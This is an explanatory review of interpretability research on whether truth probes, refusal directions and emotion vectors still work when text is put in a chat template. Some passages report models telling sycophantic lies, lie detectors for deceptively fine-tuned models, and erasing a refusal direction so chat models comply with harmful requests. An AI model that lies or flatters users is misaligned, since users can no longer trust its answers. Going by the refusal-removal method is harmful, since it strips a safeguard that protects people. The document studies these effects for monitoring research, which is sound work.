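# Do a language model's internal representations change when text is framed as an assistant conversation?

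## What the chat format adds to a text, and what it means for a representation to change

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text in tokens (words or parts of words), and to make each prediction it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Researchers have found patterns in those numbers that match concepts people can name, such as whether a statement is true, which emotion a passage expresses, or whether the model is about to refuse a request. They often look for these patterns in plain text, such as single sentences, short stories or web pages, because it is easy to collect and label.

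But researchers mostly want to use these patterns on chatbots, where a pattern for truth might help catch a false answer. Unlike a web page, a chatbot's input has special markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, and its content is mostly questions and requests. The network has also usually been trained further since it learned from web pages. After these changes, a pattern could keep its meaning, lose it, or keep it in a form that the old measuring tool no longer reads correctly.

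### From base model to chat model

Developers first train the network to predict the next token on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. When given an instruction, a base model continues it as it would any other text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide to language models, shows this behavior in a small base model. If asked for a recipe, a base model might well produce a second request for a recipe, since one request often follows another on a forum page.

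Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole path for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model is pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected data ("midtraining"), then on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text it can handle. Post-training follows in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies. Preference tuning trains it to favor the better of two replies. Reinforcement learning then rewards replies that pass a check, such as a correct answer to a math problem. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

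Fine-tuning often treats the two sides of a conversation differently. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a small model from the earlier OLMo 2 family whose fine-tuning objective counts only the assistant's tokens and uses the user's words as context. Fine-tuning produces a model that writes as one particular character, the assistant persona, when given the right format.

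The base model has already seen conversations, because Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data into midtraining, with blank lines between the messages. They left out the chat template (the fixed layout that shows whose turn it is) and its special markers after a trial in which models trained on the markers kept emitting them in their answers. The score on a set of grade-school math problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the grading program could no longer parse the output. With the same layout written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02, so the team attributed the drop to the new tokens rather than the conversational layout. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, describes introducing chat markers during midtraining. The markers' vectors had stayed at random values until then. In the larger of the two models, the mismatch with ordinary tokens destabilized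 training, and the team fixed it by starting each marker's vector at the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell it out.

These engineering details matter for experiments. When someone wraps a base model's input in a chat template, the model may have learned to process the template's tokens well or hardly at all, depending on its training recipe.

### One sentence in two wrappings

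When a Llama 3.1 base model receives the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." as raw text, its input is only a beginning-of-text marker followed by the sentence.

The chat template in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation puts the same six words in the middle of a longer sequence. The sequence starts with a beginning-of-text marker and a header, which consists of an opening marker, the word "system" and a closing marker. A system message follows. In Meta's example, it contains the model's knowledge cutoff date, today's date, and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant". An end-of-turn marker closes that message, and a second header, with the word "user", introduces the sentence about Paris. Another end-of-turn marker follows, then a header with the word "assistant", after which the prompt ends and the model starts to write.

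The network still processes all of this as one sequence of tokens to continue. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models, calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. Because the model is continuing a sequence, it may carry on with the user's message instead of replying if the last header is missing. Templates differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models in the guide, come from the same base model but use different markers, and the guide warns of "drastically worse performance" if someone mixes them up.

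Some templates also insert text automatically. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the software that prepares input for the Dream-7B models adds a default system message. Two researchers who both report using the chat template may therefore have given their models different texts.

In a typical language model, the computation at each position cannot use later text. The system message and user header can therefore change what the network computes at the word "Paris", but the end-of-turn marker and assistant header cannot, because they come after it. These last two add positions that the raw text lacks, where researchers can take measurements.

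### Activations, directions and the tools that use them

At every layer, the network holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. This vector, h, has d dimensions, where d is often several thousand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how each layer adds two terms to the vector from the layer below. The first comes from attention, which moves information between token positions, and the second from a small network that works on each position separately. Attention is how a header can influence a later sentence.

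A direction is a line in this space along which a concept varies. If w is a vector along that line, the dot product w·h (the sum of the two vectors' entry-by-entry products) measures how far the activation h lies along it. A common way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it.

A linear probe adds a threshold:

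score = w·h + b

Training picks the weights w and the number b so that positive examples score above zero and negative ones below. Probes are usually graded by accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of zero. The AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Changing b can change the accuracy but not the AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the examples.

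A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, as Barez and colleagues stress. Steering is one way to test whether it does. The researcher replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is the direction and α the strength, and checks whether the output changes. A related intervention erases the direction w by subtracting from h its component along w.

A probe needs labeled examples of a concept that someone chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It has an encoder, which turns h into a much longer list of numbers z, and a decoder, which rebuilds h from z. Training asks for a faithful rebuild while keeping almost all of z at zero; that mostly-zero list is the sparse code. In the version that Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use:

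z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc), and rebuilt h = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are tables of learned weights, the b's are learned offsets, and TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. The dictionaries have 65,536 features each, of which 100 are active at a time. An activation at "Paris" might break down into a large amount of "French geography", a smaller amount of "encyclopedia style" and 98 other features.

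Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder row determines when it fires, and its decoder column determines what it adds to the rebuilt activation.

### Four things that change together

A researcher who trains a probe on sentences in a base model and then runs it on a chatbot's conversations has usually changed four things at once.

Post-training changes the model's weights, so the same tokens produce different activations than before. This factor does not apply when researchers use only the chat model and give it text without a template, as many do.

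The chat format adds template tokens to the text. Those that come before the content can change the activations at the content tokens through attention, and they also move the content to later positions in the sequence.

The genre of the content changes as well. Web prose consists largely of statements about the world, while conversations have questions, requests, first-person replies and a good deal of politeness. The conversational genre and the chat template usually occur together, but a user's message can contain an encyclopedia paragraph, and a dialogue can be written as a play script with no special markers.

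The read-out position, meaning the token or tokens whose activations the probe uses, tends to change too. For a single sentence, the natural choice is the last word or the full stop. In chat, researchers may use the last token of the assistant header or average over the whole reply. The network is predicting the start of the next sentence at the full stop and the start of an answer at the end of the header, so there is no strong reason to expect the same information in the same form at both positions.

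These factors are sometimes hard to separate, even in careful experiments. When Galichin and colleagues compare how a base model and its chat version process the same instructions, they read the chat model's representations at the last token of the template. The base model has no template, so they add a line break after the instruction and read there. Elsewhere in the same work, they separate two of the factors by comparing a base model on web text, the same base model on chat data, and the chat model on chat data. Only the data changes between the first two conditions, and only the weights change between the last two.

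Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim that a model represents a feature along a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the set of data. Moving from raw text to chat can change the model (its weights), the location (the read-out position) and the data (template and genre) at once. The definition of the feature may also become less clear. "True" is a clear enough label for a sentence about Paris, but much less clear for a six-sentence reply with one mistake in it.

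The first thing to check in any study of this question is which of the four factors it held fixed. If the same weights process the same sentence with and without a template, and the probe reads the same word both times, only the template can have caused a difference in the score. If all four factors changed and the probe failed, any of them could be responsible. Success is easier to interpret, because a probe that still works after all four have changed works despite those changes, at least in combination, unless it relies on a shortcut that both datasets share, such as sentence length.

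### What can happen to a probe

"The representation changed" can describe quite different events, as a two-dimensional toy example shows. Suppose that on raw text, every true statement sits at the point (1, 0) and every false one at (−1, 0). The probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so its score is the first coordinate. It labels a statement true when the score is above zero, and it makes no mistakes. Now suppose the same statements, half of them true, appear in a chat.

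| In chat | True statements | False statements | Scores (true, false) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1, −1 | 100% | 1 |
| Offset | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 3, 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Rotation | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0, 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Inversion | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1, 1 | 0% | 0 |

With an offset, every point moves by (2, 0). The probe still ranks every true statement above every false one, but it labels them all true, so a monitor with a fixed threshold would be useless. Moving the threshold (b = −2) fixes this completely. A paper that reports only the AUROC would show no change if it computes the AUROC on chat alone. If it pools the raw and chat statements, the true statements in raw text tie with the false ones in chat at a score of 1, and the AUROC falls to 0.875.

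Rotation gives the same 50% accuracy for another reason. The model still separates true from false statements as sharply as before, but along the second coordinate, which has zero weight in this probe, so changing the threshold doesn't help. A new probe with w = (0, 1), trained on chat, would be perfect. If the true and false statements had instead collapsed onto a single point, the old probe would do just as badly, and so would any new one. Retraining on chat therefore distinguishes a concept that moved from one that disappeared. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem for feature dictionaries, where directions can rotate during fine-tuning and current methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

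An inverted probe misclassifies every statement, so reversing the sign of w makes it perfectly accurate again. It is therefore more informative than a probe that performs at chance. In practice, though, someone who trusts the old sign will mistake every false statement for a true one, and vice versa.

Real activations are scattered, which makes the cases less distinct. Suppose the points are spread around their positions with a standard deviation of σ in each direction, and the line between true and false turns by an angle θ. The probe's AUROC is then Φ(√2·cos θ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and no turn or offset, the AUROC is 0.92 and the accuracy is 84%. An offset of (2, 0) leaves the AUROC at 0.92 but lowers the accuracy to 58%. A turn of 60 degrees with no offset lowers the AUROC to 0.76 and the accuracy to 69%.

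Doubling the scatter without turning the direction gives the same two numbers, 0.76 and 69%, so the old probe's results cannot distinguish a partly turned direction from an unchanged one in noisier data. The results of a probe trained on enough chat examples can again distinguish them, because its score returns to 0.92 after the turn but stays at 0.76 under the extra noise. Without that comparison, a transfer score is hard to interpret.

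The same four events affect steering differently from probing. Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one on raw text gives the steering vector (2, 0). Under an offset, adding this vector to a false statement at (1, 0) moves it to (3, 0), exactly where the true statements now are, so steering can still work after a change that makes the probe's threshold wrong. Erasing the direction works less well under an offset. It sends every point to (0, 0), but the midpoint between true and false has moved to (2, 0), so the network ends up with activations unlike any it normally produces in chat. After a rotation, the steering vector moves a false statement from (0, −1) to (2, −1), which is no closer to true on the coordinate that now separates true from false. After an inversion, it moves false statements further from the true ones. In all these cases, whether the model's answers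 change still depends on what the later layers do with the direction.

The four cases leave out one more kind of change, in which a feature keeps its meaning but fires on different inputs. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and define it as "systematic changes in when and how already existing features activate". For example, a feature for apology might fire on web text where somebody says sorry in a letter or forum post. In a chat model, it might also fire at the assistant header after a question the model cannot answer, before the model has generated any of the reply. The dictionary would be the same as before, but the network would now add the feature's direction to its activations on new inputs.

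Barez and colleagues hold that a feature's activation should predict the concept and that changing the feature should affect the related behavior. Drift can weaken the first relationship without affecting the second. If adding the apology feature still makes the model apologize in both formats, there is a good case that the feature's meaning has not changed. But in chat the feature also fires on questions the model could not answer, so a researcher who labeled it from letters and forum posts and now uses it to count apologies in chat will count those questions too.

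## Truth probes trained on plain statements and tested in conversations

Research on truth probes started with single sentences. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran short factual statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", through language models and found that the activations for true and false statements separate along a single direction. The next year Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler reported that a probe trained on statements like these could also detect lies in short chats. If that held generally, developers could train a lie detector for chatbots on true and false statements about cities, animals and chemical symbols, without labeled conversations.

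Later work has narrowed the claim a good deal. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, pointed out that the 2024 test used only a few, similar chats, all ending with the true or false statement. They tested conversations that continue after that statement.

### Small talk after the falsehood

The study used 5,202 labeled statements on six topics, some of them negated, and wrote each one into three conversational formats in which an assistant makes the claim at the end. Each format also had three longer versions, which added small talk after the claim, a fixed closing phrase, or both, making twelve conversational datasets in total. Two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, processed these texts. Each probe was trained on activations at the last token of the text, at layers from 12 to 20. A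 probe tested on cities in one format, for example, was trained on the other five topics in another format.

Probes trained on the plain statements worked surprisingly well on the short conversations but very poorly on the ones with small talk. Training on a short conversational format instead did not help, so the change from statements to conversations was not the main obstacle. The special probe from the 2024 work failed in the same way.

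The researchers wrote the assistant's lines in advance, so a "lie" here is only a false statement, made without intent. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists off-policy text (text the model did not write itself) among the known reasons lie probes do badly, along with negation, writing style and the probability of the text. But the short and long conversations were equally off-policy, so off-policy text cannot explain the gap between them.

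An offset cannot explain it either, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens removed any offset before training by subtracting from every activation the average for its format and topic. In the toy example of an offset, subtracting the chat average of (2, 0) would restore the old probe's perfect accuracy. The good results on short conversations therefore show that the direction survived, but not whether a fixed threshold would have. They acknowledge that their probe cannot judge a single new conversation unless someone supplies the right average. That average also depends on how many of the statements are true, which is what a lie detector is supposed to determine.

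### How much of the failure is about where the probe reads

Small talk that follows a falsehood cannot change the activations at the falsehood, because the model computes them without using later text. A probe that read the last word of the false claim would give the same score in the short conversation and the long one. The failure that Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found therefore occurs only at the new read-out position, and is not evidence that the model represents the claim itself differently in a longer chat. This is only partly reassuring in practice, because a monitor would have to know where the claims are.

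Information about the claim's truth may be missing, or in another form, at the end of the small talk because the network is predicting what comes next, which depends little on whether an earlier remark was true. The researchers suspected that the last token attends less to the claim when other text comes between them.

A result from question answering is consistent with this. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements and tested them on questions with answers, using the base model Llama-3.1-8B. The probes, applied to the last token of the answer, transferred well to both multiple-choice and trivia questions. When five worked examples came before the question, the probe's scores hardly changed whether all five were correct or three were wrong, because they depended mainly on the final answer. This is useful for checking the last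 claim in a text, but in a chat that ends in small talk, the probe would miss an earlier lie.

Their probe was also modestly useful for filtering the model's trivia answers. Of the answers they sampled, 55.29% were correct. The probe accepted about 80% of the sampled answers, and 64.06% of those were correct, so only about one in five of the rejected answers was correct.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tried to improve transfer to long conversations by ending every text, in training and testing, with a key phrase telling the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly in all three formats and in both models, but transfer among the short formats got slightly worse. A control phrase telling the model to count the letters in the conversation worked less well than the key phrase but better than adding no phrase. Some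 of the benefit therefore comes from applying the probe at the same closing words in every text, and the rest from asking about truth.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) separated the effects of a prompt's wording and punctuation, though for single statements rather than conversations. It compared a bare statement, read at its full stop, with a prompt that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, read at the colon. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two truth directions had low cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them), and for simple facts they were almost at right angles. Replacing the colon with a period changed little, so the punctuation mark was not responsible for the difference.

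When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", so that the probe read the statement's own full stop, the direction stayed close to the one for the bare statement. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with meaningless words, the direction moved away from the bare-statement direction, though less than with the real question. The large change therefore came from reading where the model was about to answer, especially when the question was about truth.

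The assistant header in a chat template is more like "Answer:" than like a full stop. If the result carries over, the change should be larger at the header than at the user's last word. But Poulis and colleagues used questions in ordinary words and did not compare inputs with and without a chat template.

### Layers and negation

The choice of layer can reverse a probe's classifications even when the token stays the same. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 on, but at layers 4 to 10 they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

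In 2024, Bürger and his co-authors explained why truth probes fail on negated statements by identifying two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction accounts for at different layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and his co-authors had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the reversing one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions describe a stage in the model's processing and not a fixed property of how it represents truth.

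Bao and colleagues put more weight on the model's ability. Their probes failed to generalize from affirmative to negated statements on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success. They also probed only one layer per model. For the Llama-3.1-8B base model they used layer 12, around the depth where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched in the chat version. Some of the smaller model's apparent limitation may therefore come from probing too early a layer.

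Task difficulty also affects how well a probe transfers. A probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country reached an AUROC of only 0.57 when the list grew to five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The longer lists therefore carry a readable truth signal, and the first probe failed partly because that signal lies along a different direction. The best score is also lower for the longer lists, which suggests that their signal is weaker.

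### Training the probe inside the template

One direct way to account for the chat format is to train the probe on statements placed in that format. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same true and false statements in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. For the first, they used bare text and read the model's activations at the statement's final token. For the second, they placed the statement in the assistant's turn, after a user's request for a fact, and read the activations at the end-of-turn marker.

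The researchers tested both probes on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, some written as the ordinary assistant and some as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probe trained on bare text reached an AUROC of 0.628, and the one trained in the chat format reached 0.899. These figures could partly reflect the system prompts, which differed between the honest and false answers. When the researchers put both kinds of answer under the same character's prompt, the probe trained in the chat format kept its advantage, scoring 0.885 against 0.607.

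The template and the read-out position changed together, so it is unclear which produced the improvement. The chat-trained probe also detected more than truth. In another test, a user asked for a sum with the answer in square brackets, and the researchers compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. Both probes ranked the wrong answers above the right ones, with AUROCs of 0.070 and 0.105, apparently because they scored answers higher for following the instruction. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included questions with instructions to answer incorrectly. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test and 0.976 on the answers under a shared prompt.

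Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later used an idea similar to the key phrase in a deception monitor. In *Did you lie?*, they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and used a probe to read the yes-or-no token of its reply. Unlike earlier researchers who used such questions, they generally trained the probe on conversations that already included the question. The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.81 on models instructed to lie and 0.65 on models fine-tuned to hide something.

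When von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe of this type, it scored 0.901 on the characters' answers under their original prompts but 0.328 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt. A follow-up question gives the probe a standard place to read, but there the model is computing its answer to a question about itself, which may depend on the character it is playing.

### Different kinds of falsehood

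*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on statements that were already in the assistant's turn, usually after the user message "Please tell me a fact," and averaged the activations over the assistant's words. Both choices avoid the problems of probes trained on bare statements, so the study shows more about changes in content than changes in template.

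The team collected five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of them transferred well to the others. It also worked on some existing tests in which models lie to achieve a goal.

The probes performed barely better than chance on two other datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first contains sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who favored a particular answer. They kept cases where the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user, and paired them with cases where it had no need to change its answer. Prompts in the second dataset begin with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because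 the user expects falsehoods, the researchers counted true statements as lies.

The dataset in the second failure has reversed labels, so a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would score 0, and one that tracked honesty in the researchers' sense would score 1. The actual probe scored near 0.55, so it did neither reliably. A probe trained on the reversed data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so its predictions were partly inverted.

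But when the team trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on each of them, so the information was still there. They conclude that a model has some truth directions that work everywhere, some that work for only one kind of truth, and others in between, and that training on one kind picks up a mixture of these. This also explains why earlier researchers reported both a universal truth direction and probes that failed to transfer.

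They found a good predictor of transfer in a modified cosine similarity between two probe directions a and b:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The 98% figure is less surprising given that the formula is a correlation, since a probe whose scores rise and fall with a good probe's scores will usually be good too.

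Ordinary cosine similarity counts all 8,192 coordinates of the activation space equally, although the data vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Two probes can therefore differ mainly in directions along which the data barely vary, and still classify statements the same way. The definitional probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements even though ordinary cosines were near zero for most pairs of datasets. The near-right angles that Poulis and colleagues measured between prompt wordings are therefore weak evidence on their own. Their transfer tests partly support those measurements, since transfer dropped sharply at some layers for simple facts.

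Directions that detected truth well did not steer the model well. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering with directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, by 0.05 on average in log-probability, while steering with the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring even if it plays no causal role in the model's answers.

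The paper also compared base models with their chat versions. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the Llama base models, but 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. The directions for sycophancy and for the other kinds of truth were also less similar after post-training. The paper suggests that this separation might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

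The data don't fully support that explanation. The comparison shows only that the two changes occur together, and the starting score of 0.74 was not strong. In the Qwen models, the separation appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily. The sycophantic examples are answers that a model itself changed, so the base and chat models may not have been tested on the same set. Still, the drop in the Llama models is large enough to suggest that post-training can move the representation of one kind of falsehood away from the rest.

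### Truth and refusal before and after post-training

Post-training seems to change very little for plain facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version and with a version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. They computed the truth direction as the difference between the average last-token activations for true and false statements. The main text and an appendix are inconsistent about whether four labeled examples preceded each statement during this step.

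Each probe was trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. On statements about cities, the Instruct model's own probe classified 94.65% of that model's activations correctly, and the base model's probe classified 95.91% of them correctly. Across all six topics, replacing the Instruct model's probe with the base model's changed accuracy by between −2.29 and +3.76 percentage points. In the Mistral-7B models, the largest change was a gain of 4.72 points.

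Steering transferred just as well. Du and colleagues added or subtracted the truth direction to flip the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE", and measured how far the probabilities moved toward a complete flip. For statements about cities, the Instruct model's own direction moved its probabilities 88% of the way, and the base model's direction moved them 90%.

The result was different for refusal. The team found a refusal direction the same way, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They erased it to make the model stop refusing harmful requests, or added it to make the model refuse harmless ones. The table shows the share of the chat models' replies that began with a refusal phrase.

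| Chat model | Harmful: unchanged | Harmful: own direction erased | Harmful: base direction erased | Harmless: unchanged | Harmless: own direction added | Harmless: base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's direction had little effect on the chat model. Du and colleagues draw the same conclusion for Qwen, but their numbers are less clear there. Erasing the base model's direction cut the Qwen chat model's refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, while erasing the chat model's own direction cut them to 4%. Adding the base model's direction, however, worked poorly.

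Adding the refusal direction from the Llama model that had only supervised fine-tuning made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests, and erasing it cut refusals of harmful requests to 36%. These results suggest that much of the Instruct model's refusal direction was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training.

The tests for truth and refusal were not equally strict, so their different results don't by themselves show that post-training preserves a model's representation of truth and rewrites its representation of refusal. For truth, the models received plain statements and the probe read the same position in each. For refusal, the chat models received their official templates, while the base models received improvised ones. The best token for extracting the refusal direction also differed in Llama. It was the fourth from the end in the base model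 and the last in the Instruct model. Gemma offers a better comparison because the researchers read the last token in both versions and gave the base model a template with similar markers. The base model's direction still failed there, so the choice of token probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

The base models also refused few harmful requests. The Llama base model refused 21% of them, compared with 98% for the Instruct model. When a model mostly complies, subtracting its activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones may yield a direction that represents dangerous subjects more than refusal. If so, the direction that failed to transfer partly represented a different concept.

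### Weights, format and position

The comparisons differ in which factors they changed, and it helps to set them side by side.

| Comparison | Weights | Format | Read-out position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements to short chats (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens) | same | changed | end of text, with the claim last | good transfer after centering |
| Short chats to chats with small talk (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens) | same | longer | after the small talk | poor transfer |
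| Question placed before a statement (Poulis and colleagues) | same | question added | statement's full stop in both | similar direction |
| Question before, "Answer:" after (Poulis and colleagues) | same | question and cue added | moved to the cue | direction turned |
| Truth in base and chat models (Du and colleagues) | changed | same | same | accuracy within 5 points |
| Refusal in base and chat models (Du and colleagues) | changed | changed | changed in Llama | mostly poor transfer |

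For simple facts, a truth probe's accuracy depends much more on the token position where it is read than on whether the weights come from the base model or its chat version. A probe trained on the base model can work almost as well on the chat version, yet fail within a single model when a few friendly remarks follow the claim. The change in weights may matter more for behavior that post-training is meant to shape, such as refusing requests or agreeing with users, but the evidence for that is less well controlled.

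The effect of the chat template alone is still uncertain, because none of these comparisons applies one probe to the same word in the same sentence, in the same model, with and without the template. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly recommends scoring one frozen truth direction across all conditions and reporting the results beside those of probes retrained for each condition. It also advises choosing token positions with the template in mind, because "the third token from the end" can be a different marker in different models. Von Klinski and colleagues note that truth representations can drift far over the course of a conversation, so even a carefully placed probe may not stay accurate throughout a long chat.

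## Emotion vectors taken from stories and read in the Assistant's turns

Research on emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's chat models, compares the same text in the same model with and without a conversation around it, which the truth studies do not do. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 171 emotions from short stories, then measured these directions, which they call emotion vectors, in the model's conversations. The vectors represent the model's concepts of emotions such as fear, and the researchers do not claim that the model feels them.

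### From stories to vectors

The team started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a student whose scholarship application fails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each pairing of word and topic, 205,200 in all. The team told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey an athlete's nervousness through details such as pacing and sweaty palms.

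The researchers then ran the stories back through the model. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, because the emotion should be apparent by then. They averaged again over all stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions:

u_e = (average for emotion e) − (average over all emotions)

The stories for each emotion covered the same topics in the same style, so the subtraction removes what all the stories share, including the story format.

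To remove other influences, they used emotionally neutral dialogues in which a person asks an AI for information or help. They found the principal components of the activations on these dialogues (the directions p_1, p_2 and so on along which the activations vary most), kept enough of them to account for 50% of the variance, and subtracted them from each vector:

v_e = u_e − Σ (u_e·p_k) p_k

The cleaning step used neutral dialogues labeled "Human" and "Assistant", so the final vectors do not come only from stories. It removed directions along which these dialogues vary for reasons unrelated to emotion, which may help the vectors work in chat. But Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings also hold without this step.

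The researchers usually measured an emotion at a token by taking the cosine similarity between the emotion's vector and the activation there, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

### The colon before the reply

In the study's prompts, "Assistant:" comes just before the reply, so its colon is in the same position as the end of the assistant header in Llama's template. The researchers first measured the emotion vectors' activity at this colon after twelve user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog that died that morning. The vector for the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" vector was active after all twelve messages, even one from a user furious at a coworker, which suggests that activations at the colon reflect a sympathetic reply as well as the user's feelings.

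To separate the two, the researchers wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone from the user's. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The values at the period near the end of the user's message barely correlated with those at the colon (r = 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). The model then wrote the first 20 tokens of each reply, and the researchers averaged the values over them. These averages correlated much more strongly with the values at the colon (r = 0.87) than with those at the period (r = 0.59).

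So a fixed vector can give sensible readings at two positions a few tokens apart but measure different things at each. At the colon, it mostly measures the tone of the coming reply. The truth directions also depended on the read-out position, but in their case the direction itself changed.

There are only eight prompts, and "loving" rises at the colon in all of them. Part of the 0.87 may therefore reflect a tone common to most of the Assistant's replies rather than differences between them.

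Relying on an emotion vector's value at a single punctuation mark can also be risky. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the method on Google's base model Gemma 2 27B and ran the vectors over 47,274 documents, including real chatbot conversations. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the highest-scoring token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a function word or whitespace. Many of the numerals came from "NAME_1" and similar placeholders for people's names in the conversations. The surrounding passages mostly fit the emotion, so the vectors identified the right passage more reliably than the right word. Separate evidence supports using the colon in Sonnet 4.5, because the values there predict the reply, but the header in another model would need the same check.

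The results also depend on the layer. In another prompt, a cheerful user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asks for more. Early layers showed no systematic difference at the number, but in late layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose. This difference appeared within the user's message, although the user sounded happy in both versions. A vector's value on the user's words can therefore reflect the model's assessment of the situation, not only the emotion the user expresses.

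### Steering the Assistant's choices

The team also examined whether the vectors affect the model's behavior in chat. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, from explaining science to helping someone commit fraud, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a chess rating based on wins and losses. They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the vectors on the words describing the activity. The "blissful" vector's values correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74.

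The researchers then steered with 35 of the vectors, adding each one to the model's activations over the descriptions of half the activities. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. The more positively a vector had correlated with preference before steering, the more it tended to raise the scores (r = 0.85). Vectors extracted from stories about fictional characters can therefore change the choices the model makes as the Assistant.

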